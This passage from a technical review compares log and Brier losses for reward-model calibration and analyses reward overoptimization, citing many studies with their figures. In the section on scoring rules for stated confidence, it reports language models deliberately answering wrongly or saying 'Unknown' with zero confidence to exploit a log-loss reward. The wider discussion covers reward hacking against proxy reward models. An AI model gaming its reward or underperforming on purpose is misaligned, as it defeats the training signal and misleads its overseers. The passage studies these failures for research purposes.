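| Weight penalty, 0.05 · m² | 1.63 | 3.36 | 5.25 |
| Early stopping, at s = 5.76 | 1.63 | 4.00 | 6.35 |
| Temperature scaling, after s = 10,000 | 1.63 | 2.04 | 2.45 |

A weight penalty balances the pull of the labels against the size of the margin, so more labels support a larger margin. Early stopping has a similar effect because 100 labels push the margin 100 times as hard as one label does. Temperature scaling divides every margin by the same number T, here 5.64. The developer applies it after long training has pushed all three margins very high, and dividing by T can't make them reflect how many labels each pair has. The pair with 100 unanimous labels gets a probability of only 0.92, compared with 0.995 under the weight penalty.

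Temperature scaling nevertheless takes little compute and is hard to get badly wrong. A developer fits one number, T, by minimising the log loss on held-out labels, and scaling leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. If some of the held-out labels are flipped, though, fitting T this way calibrates the model to the noisy labels. A developer who knows the flip rate can instead fit T using the loss with an error term.

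*WildReward* (2026) used a related method, Platt scaling, which multiplies the score difference by one fitted number and adds another before applying the logistic function. It fitted the two numbers on half of the Normal split of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and got an ECE below 3% on the other half. Both halves came from the same source, so the result doesn't show whether the correction would hold for prompts from other sources. For a preference probability, the added constant should be zero, because swapping the two responses has to turn p into 1 − p.

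When tuning early stopping or weight penalties, a developer should track log or Brier loss on held-out data, because accuracy can stay flat or keep improving while margins become too large. Early stopping has a further problem, which is that the model learns some pairs more slowly than others. Pairs of similar responses produce small gradients, so the model may still be underconfident about them when it is already overconfident about other pairs.

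A weight penalty can be too small to have a noticeable effect. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model on about 80,000 pairs for two epochs, in batches of 128, with a weight decay of 0.001 and a peak learning rate of 0.000001. At each step, the AdamW optimiser shrinks weights by a fraction equal to the product of these two rates, so about 1,300 steps would shrink them by roughly one part in a million. The length of the run limited the margins instead. *RewardUQ* adds two penalties when training groups of small reward networks. One keeps the weights near their starting values, and the other pulls the sum of a pair's two rewards towards zero. Only the first limits the margin, since rewards of 50 and −50 also add up to zero.

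How strongly a given penalty regularises depends on the loss. With the penalty in the table, the margin for the pair with one label would settle at 1.03 under the Brier loss, because that loss has a smaller gradient. Someone comparing the two losses at the same penalty could therefore mistake stronger regularisation for better calibration.

### How well calibrated reward models are

Published measurements of calibration range from good to poor, depending heavily on the test data. The best results come from models selected partly for calibration. *RewardUQ* trained models with the log loss on about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. For models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the ECE was below 0.1 for every method. These results reflect careful tuning, because the researchers excluded training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data. The smaller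 models' predictions clustered around 50%, but their high-confidence predictions were slightly overconfident. The paper attributes the diminishing returns from larger models to their greater overconfidence.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the log loss of an ordinary eight-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench's four categories. The last column gives the log loss of a model with the same accuracy whose confidence on every pair equals that accuracy.

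| Category | Accuracy | Log loss | Log loss at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0% | 0.180 | 0.199 |
| Chat Hard | 48.8% | 1.040 | 0.693 |
| Safety | 75.3% | 0.519 | 0.559 |
| Reasoning | 93.8% | 0.383 | 0.234 |

On Chat Hard, where the pairs are designed to be tricky, the model was no more accurate than chance but was often confident. Setting all its margins to zero would have reduced the loss by a third. The Reasoning result is harder to interpret. The loss of 0.383 could come from a few very confident mistakes, but it would be the same if the model had given its preferred response a probability of about 0.72 in every pair, which would make it underconfident.

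Sun and colleagues propose replacing each reward with a bell-shaped distribution of possible rewards, while still training with the log loss. On Chat Hard, this lowered the loss only to 1.020, and averaging five ordinary models lowered it to 1.028. Both losses are still well above 0.693, which a model would get by giving each response in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

Calibration tends to improve with accuracy. Thies and colleagues measured it for reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses. They converted the four rewards into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. Models with lower ECE generally ranked higher on the benchmark. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that in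 the last two, a small slip can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows the same pattern for models that assign probabilities to grades of quality. The baseline had 69.6% accuracy and an ECE of 26.7%, while the best model had 90.9% accuracy and an ECE of 5.2%. The researchers first merged the grades into "bad", "normal" and "good", so these ECEs aren't comparable with those for pairs.

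Part of the link may be an artefact of easy tests. A model with 99% confidence is only slightly overconfident on pairs where it is right 97% of the time, but badly overconfident on pairs where it is right 60% of the time. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges that state their own confidence looked well calibrated on RewardBench, where their accuracy was high, and overconfident on harder data.

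### Eight losses and one accuracy score

Liu and colleagues at Skywork ran one of the broadest comparisons of reward model losses. They trained Gemma-2-27B with each of eight losses and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | Average accuracy | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (log loss) | 93.8% | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Bradley-Terry with a temperature | 93.7% | 94.3% | 91.7% |
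| Focal | 93.6% | 94.3% | 91.8% |
| Focal with a penalty on near-ties | 93.4% | 93.9% | 91.5% |
| Hinge | 93.3% | 94.1% | 90.2% |
| Tempered log | 92.9% | 96.4% | 87.4% |
| Squared margin error | 92.3% | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Cross-entropy on separate scores | 87.6% | 74.9% | 87.3% |

The team concludes that the log loss is the best overall, but its lead over the next four losses is at most half a point. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, so an accuracy near 94% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The average also rose by half a point when the team removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark and retrained with the same loss. The loss that scores each response separately as good or bad was clearly the worst. It doesn't depend on the margin between the two responses' scores, so when a response wins one comparison and loses another, its score is pushed both up and down.

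None of these figures measures calibration, because multiplying every reward by ten would leave accuracy unchanged. Dividing margins by a temperature inside the loss multiplies the ideal rewards by that temperature, but it changed average accuracy by only 0.1 points. The tempered log is a more extreme case. Liu and colleagues made its temper parameter negative, which turns the loss into (1 − p^a)/a with a above 1. When annotators are split 70–30, this loss is lowest at an infinite margin, so its rewards can't represent disagreement. Its accuracy was still within a point of the log loss's.

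The Brier loss with a logistic link was not among the eight. The squared margin error is the version with a linear link, but it behaves so differently that its low score is weak evidence about the logistic version.

### The nearest tests of the Brier loss

No published experiment appears to train the same pairwise reward model with the log loss and the Brier loss and compare their calibration. Fujisawa and colleagues included the Brier loss as one setting in their DPO test, but measured only sentiment scores and the detection of flipped labels.

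Radharapu and colleagues used a Brier loss on pairwise judgements, but to train a linear probe rather than a reward model. The probe is a small model that reads an AI judge's internal activations to predict whether the judge picked the right response. On human preference data like that used for training, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had an ECE of 0.047, compared with 0.121 for the judge's own stated confidence. On RewardBench the probe did worse than the stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.067 compared with 0.045, because it was underconfident on easy pairs. They didn't train a probe with the log loss, so the Brier loss may have contributed nothing to the result.

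Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained two classifiers, one with each loss, to predict whether another model had answered a question correctly. The training data came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The last two columns show averages over six unrelated datasets. AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher probability than an incorrect one.

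| Training loss | ECE | Brier loss | AUROC | ECE, new datasets | Brier loss, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Brier | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The classifier trained with the log loss was better calibrated, and it even had the lower Brier loss on new datasets. This result comes from one task with reliable labels, so it is weak evidence about flipped preferences. But it is evidence against assuming that slower margin growth makes classifiers trained with the Brier loss better calibrated in practice.

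### Scoring rules for stated confidence

Researchers have compared the log and Brier rules more thoroughly in a different setting, where reinforcement learning rewards a language model for stating its confidence accurately as a number. That model also chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts, so it can make the prediction easier by changing its answer, whereas a reward model can't change which response the annotator preferred.

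Damani and colleagues reward a model with 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier loss of its stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p honestly, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

With the Brier term, the expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model gains by giving its best answer. With the log loss, the expected reward is p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, so the model can get a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Using the Brier term, Damani and colleagues lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost no change in accuracy.

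*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models exploit this loophole in practice. In theory, a model under the log version should fail on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65%. Doubling the Brier term opens the same loophole below 50%. The table shows the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed.

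| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier or log alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models gave up on hard questions first, as the theory predicts, and some answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A small enough log term did no visible harm, so the log rule is usable if the correctness reward outweighs it.

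Forecasting offers a cleaner comparison, because a model can't influence whether an event happens. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events with five strictly proper rules as rewards, then tested it on 965 new questions. The Beta(2,8) rule puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight on errors near 0.5.

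| Reward | ECE | Brier loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.043 | 0.1653 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.1677 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.1680 | 0.735 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.1648 | 0.751 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.1731 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.110 | 0.1861 | 0.725 |

The log rule again gave better calibration and the Brier rule slightly better discrimination, though each row comes from a single training run. Beta(8,8) did worst. This fits its weight function, which hardly penalises errors in low forecasts, and many good forecasts here are low because only 28.5% of the test events happened.

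Each news event resolves once, much as each preference pair usually has one label. But Turtel and colleagues trained for 200 steps of 32 questions, less than one pass through their 7,076 training questions, so the models had almost no chance to memorise outcomes. The team also limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the log penalty at 6.9. Training a reward model for several epochs with no cap on its margins pushes it much harder towards overconfidence under either rule.

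## How overconfident rewards lead to overoptimization

A response can get a high predicted reward because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. Searching for the highest predicted reward favors both kinds of response, so the model overestimates the selected responses more than average, even if its errors across all responses have a mean of zero.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If a response scores some distance above average, its expected true reward is above average by only a fraction of that distance:

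Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

If both standard deviations are 1, the fraction is one half. Out of 1,000 responses, the one with the highest predicted reward scores about 4.6 above average but is only 2.3 better than average. With a perfect reward model, the top-scoring response would be 3.2 better.

In this case, harder selection still improves true quality, but only half as fast as the reward model predicts. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind can't make quality fall. Quality can fall only with other kinds of errors, such as those that are occasionally enormous or that depend on the response's true quality.

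### From an error in the reward to a share of the policy

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also favors responses whose rewards are overestimated. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward / beta), so an error of z in one response's reward multiplies its odds by exp(z / beta).

Suppose beta is 0.5 and all responses are equally good, but the reward model wrongly gives one of them a reward 4 higher than the others. The reference policy produces this response once in 10,000 times. Its odds grow by a factor of exp(8), about 2,981, so the new policy produces it 23% of the time. If the extra reward is capped at ln 9, or 2.20, the factor is 81 and the new policy produces the response 0.8% of the time.

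When random slips reverse 10% of labels, a flexible model trained with a proper loss learns a margin of at most ln 9, or about 2.20. Noisy labels can therefore limit rewards by accident, and correcting for the flips removes this limit. But the limit applies only to pairs that annotators compared. They have probably never seen a response with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so its reward is an extrapolation and could be far above 2.20.

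### What beta can absorb

A developer can cancel a uniform inflation of rewards by adjusting beta, so the inflation is harmful only if they fail to do so. This adjustment can't cancel a change in the shape of the rewards.

Suppose 10% of the reference policy's responses are good, with a true and predicted reward of 1. One worthless response in 10,000 has a predicted reward of 4, and the rest have a reward of 0.

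| Predicted rewards | Beta | KL divergence | Good responses | Worthless response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 38% | 15% |
| Halved, 0.5 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 23% | 0.5% |
| Halved, 0.5 and 2 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 38% | 15% |
| Capped, 1 and 2.20 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 45% | 0.5% |
| Capped, 1 and 2.20 | 0.303 | 1.33 | 72% | 4% |

Halving the rewards makes the policy move less, which can look like an improvement, but at equal KL divergence the policy is the same as before. The cap still helps at equal KL divergence because it lowers the spurious reward without changing the genuine one. Comparing two losses at the same beta can therefore mislead, and a fair comparison uses the same KL divergence for both.

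Even changing the shape of the reward function doesn't affect best-of-n sampling unless it changes the order of the responses. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models after the experiments and note that this can't affect best-of-n. They think it probably didn't affect their reinforcement learning either, because the Adam optimiser is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

Uneven overconfidence can change how a reward model ranks responses. Suppose response A won its only comparison with a baseline response, while response B won 90 of 100. If the baseline's reward is fixed at zero, B's reward settles at 2.20 under either the log loss or the Brier loss, but A's grows without limit. In the idealised training of the previous section, A overtakes B at training time 10 under the log loss, and the Brier loss only delays this mistake until time 36.

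*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a reward that avoids this mistake because it equals the expected true reward of each response, given all the labels. For any policy that chooses responses using only those labels, the average predicted reward equals the expected true reward, so raising one raises the other and overoptimization can't occur. This reward would pull A strongly towards the average and B hardly at all. Computing it requires correct assumptions about how true rewards vary, which no scoring rule supplies.

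### The measured curves

To measure overoptimization, Gao and colleagues needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of annotators. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimized policies against the proxies. As optimization continued, the policies' scores from the gold model rose and then fell.

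Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score closely followed

- d(a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

with constants a and b fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second formula, the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods with each other, since reinforcement learning uses much more of it for the same improvement.

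The label always favoured the response with the higher gold score, so wrong labels did not cause this decline. In one check, training a proxy for four epochs instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while training for one epoch on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. Extra epochs normally inflate margins, so this result suggests that missing information did more harm than inflated rewards.

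A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, although the researchers had some evidence that this result depends on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a policy with a KL budget of K can gain at most

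σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any others. The best of 2M random draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the dataset. Ten times as many comparisons support only 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

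They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reached by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192, or by reweighting the same responses as a KL-regularised policy would. A linear fit in √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks.

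They then repeated the test for the two smaller proxies with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. The noisy labels differed from the noiseless ones in 33.6% of cases, but the line still explained about 95 to 96% of the variation. A line in log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

This is reassuring only about Bradley-Terry noise, which reverses close calls far more often than clear ones. The log loss models that noise correctly, so the noise doesn't distort the margins that a flexible model learns from many labels. Errors that are equally likely on every pair do distort them, and planted labels can distort them more. A good fit also doesn't show that noise was harmless, since noise could have lowered every peak without hurting the fit. All the proxies were trained with the log loss, so the experiment can't be used to rank scoring rules.

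### Rare responses with enormous rewards

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy away from responses where the reward model is unreliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the reference policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy can produce them in 1% of samples, which raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.15. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 samples also adds at least 10 to the average, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the probability of a reward above t is exp(−t) instead, producing rewards above 1,000 in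 1% of samples requires a KL divergence of about 9.9.

If true quality has a light tail and the reward model's errors have a heavy one, a policy can have an arbitrarily high predicted reward while being almost identical to the reference policy and no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They note that training may not find such a policy. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

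Researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for ordinary generated text looked approximately normally distributed. When the researchers searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, they found one that scored only 1.9 above the base average. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and increase KL divergence by 13.35. They did not search all possible sequences, so rare extreme rewards could still exist.

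Light tails leave the ordinary rise and fall unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on true quality, and give an example in which true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for responses with a quality below −1 or above 1, and makes larger errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on the mediocre ones in between. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet a very high predicted reward is much more likely to come from an overestimated mediocre response than from an excellent one. As selection gets harder, the average quality of selected responses approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection favours the best of the mediocre responses.)

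A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Neither the log loss nor the Brier loss bounds the reward. If a response appears in no comparison, its reward depends on how the network extrapolates, whichever loss is used.

### Whether the loss changes the curve

The most direct evidence on losses comes from DPO and its relatives. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses the hinge loss, as one method with different functions of the margin. It also lists functions that could produce new methods, including the Savage loss, which is the Brier loss with a logistic link.

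"Generalized Preference Optimization" shows that the shape of the loss at large margins determines how strongly it keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The hinge and squared losses do this more strongly than the log loss, but the difference mostly changed which beta worked best. In a controlled test modelled on Gao and colleagues' setup, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the trade-off between the two was similar across losses. Performance on a summarisation task was also similar once beta was tuned. These similarities are what the objection about scale predicts.

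Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a larger difference in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta each, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. All three methods overoptimized. With a weak penalty (a low beta), models often did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this than DPO and SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

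The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rafailov and colleagues also found that IPO generally moved less far from the reference policy at the same beta, which explains part of its advantage. The rest could come from its finite target margin. Model size mattered under every loss, and the smallest models reached much higher KL divergences and overoptimized almost at once.

They also found that, among models of the same size, accuracy at classifying preference pairs had no discernible relationship with the quality of the summaries. This casts doubt on using that accuracy to choose a loss.

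DPO has another problem that no function of the margin can fix. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one label for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the probabilities of A and B have changed by the same factor from their reference values. If A and B started with equal probabilities, a policy that splits its probability equally between them is optimal. A policy can also get arbitrarily close to the same loss while giving almost all its probability to C, which nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability to unseen responses even in a toy problem with a single preference label.

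*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) first trains an explicit preference model, then distils its knowledge directly into the policy. The method reduces variance, so the paper can prove a tighter error bound for it than for DPO with hard labels. In controlled experiments, the paper also finds that the explicit preference model is a key reason repeated rounds of DPO outperform a single offline round. If so, the source of the policy's training signal may matter more than the function used to penalise its margin.

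### Smoothing labels and centring rewards

Iterative data smoothing, which Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed in 2024, softens the labels during training by moving each one a small step towards the model's current prediction after every pass through the data. When a pair has many labels, the model reaches the right margin before those labels have moved much. The model learns slowly from a pair with only one label, and that label softens before the margin becomes extreme.

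A short calculation shows where this ends. Suppose a share f of a pair's n labels favours response A, and the labels drift at rate b. The margin moves at a speed of n times the gap between the current average label and the prediction p, while the average label moves at b times that gap in the opposite direction. Both stop when the gap closes. If the margin starts at zero, it stops where

n(f − p) = b · m.

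A penalty of ½b · m² on the margin m would give the same reward under the log loss. With b = 0.1, response A, which won its only comparison with the baseline, gets a reward of 1.63, while B, which won 90 out of 100, gets 2.17. Smoothing therefore ranks B above A, which is the more plausible order. Switching from one proper scoring rule to another doesn't do this in the long run.

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute overoptimization to the log loss, which they say makes the lengths of the network's internal vectors vary too much and so produces extreme rewards. They keep the log loss but also penalize the square of the average reward in each training batch. In their main test, they used a reward model instead of people to label 51,200 training pairs. They then trained policies against two reward models with three billion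 parameters each and tracked the true score. With the plain log loss, the true score stopped improving halfway through training, but with the penalty it kept rising.

Hong and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than their result. Differentiating their penalty gives a gradient proportional to the batch's average reward, so it is the same for every response in the batch. They write it as proportional to each response's own reward, which would restrain outliers. Because the gradient is the same for every response, the penalty doesn't limit margins, and neither does the similar penalty in *RewardUQ*. Hong and colleagues' penalty does discourage giving both responses to a prompt high rewards, or both low ones. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, so any benefit must come indirectly, through how the penalty changes what the network learns.

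On RM-Bench, where superficial style can favour the wrong response, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. Hong and colleagues also tried two other losses. The hinge loss sometimes beat the log loss on responses from unfamiliar models, while a loss that divides each margin by the size of the two rewards did worse everywhere.

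*BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on a reward model for images and text, at strengths up to 0.1, and left it out of the default recipe. *reWordBench* (2025) had more success with a more targeted penalty, which trains the reward model to give similar rewards to paraphrases of a response. According to an AI judge, the resulting model consistently selected better outputs than one with standard training. Robustness did not improve on safety prompts, probably because the training data had no explicit safety examples.

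### The case for distribution shift

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives an explanation of overoptimization that doesn't involve overconfidence. Developers train a reward model on responses from the initial policy, then use it to score responses from that policy as it changes during training. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, it learns the best approximation for the initial policy's responses. That approximation is generally not the best one for the changed policy's responses, even with unlimited labels.

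Different proper losses lead to different compromises, but a loss that depends only on the margin does not reflect which responses the policy will later produce. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model with a weight on each comparison. The weight is the probability that the current policy would produce the two responses, divided by the probability that the initial policy would. The method requires no new labels, and it outperformed standard reinforcement learning, DPO and two related methods on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

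Reweighting can magnify labeling mistakes. In the first worked example, the spurious response's probability under the policy rose from 0.01% to 23%. A comparison between it and an ordinary response would get a weight of about 1,770, so a wrong label there would count as much as 1,770 ordinary mistakes. Reweighting also cannot help if the dataset contains no such comparison. Developers can flatten the weights by raising them to a power below 1, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves some of the shift uncorrected. A power of one half would reduce the weight of 1,770 to 42.

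Experiments give more support to distribution shift than to the choice of loss as the main cause of overoptimization. Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall even with correct labels, and they found that training on more comparisons helped but training for more epochs did not. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the rank correlation between the log-loss model's scores and the true scores fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses to new prompts came from unfamiliar models. The two explanations overlap, because a model that gave modest rewards to unfamiliar responses would do less damage after the same shift.

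### Caps, ensembles and uncertainty penalties

A developer with a separate reward model can adjust its rewards after training, without changing the loss. The developer can cap the rewards, average them across an ensemble of reward models, or subtract an uncertainty penalty when the models disagree.

The table below shows the probability that the optimal policy gives the earlier response, which has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. Beta is 0.5 and all other rewards are zero. In the first column, four reward models give the response rewards of 4, 1, 0 and −1, and a developer using only one model has picked the one that gives it 4. In the other columns, all four models give it 4, wrongly in one case and correctly in the other.

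| Method | Worthless, models disagree | Worthless, models agree | Excellent, models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| One model, capped at ln 9 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Average of four | 0.07% | 23% | 23% |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.002% | 23% | 23% |

The cap works even when every model makes the same mistake, but it also lowers the score of an excellent response. Ensembles don't have this drawback, but they don't correct mistakes that all the models learned from the same labels, such as a preference for length. A 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Rafailov and colleagues, states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

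Uncertainty penalties have some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a policy trained on the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward, which is what the log loss estimates, can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The proof requires the data to cover the relevant responses well enough. Unlike a cap, a penalty can change how responses are ranked, so it can help with best-of-n sampling.

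Kwa and colleagues show that limiting a policy's average reward, instead of the reward of each response, can backfire when errors are heavy-tailed. Once the average nears its limit, the policy gains most by reducing its KL divergence. It can keep the average high with a few responses that get extreme rewards, while the rest stay no better than before. Limiting each response's reward prevents this, but can be wrong for tasks where extreme outcomes matter. Their example is a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

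DPO has no separate reward to cap or average during training, so the loss has to limit extreme rewards. IPO's target margin is one way to do this, but it distorts the probabilities. With a separate reward model, a developer can choose the scoring rule for how it handles labels and control extreme rewards afterwards.
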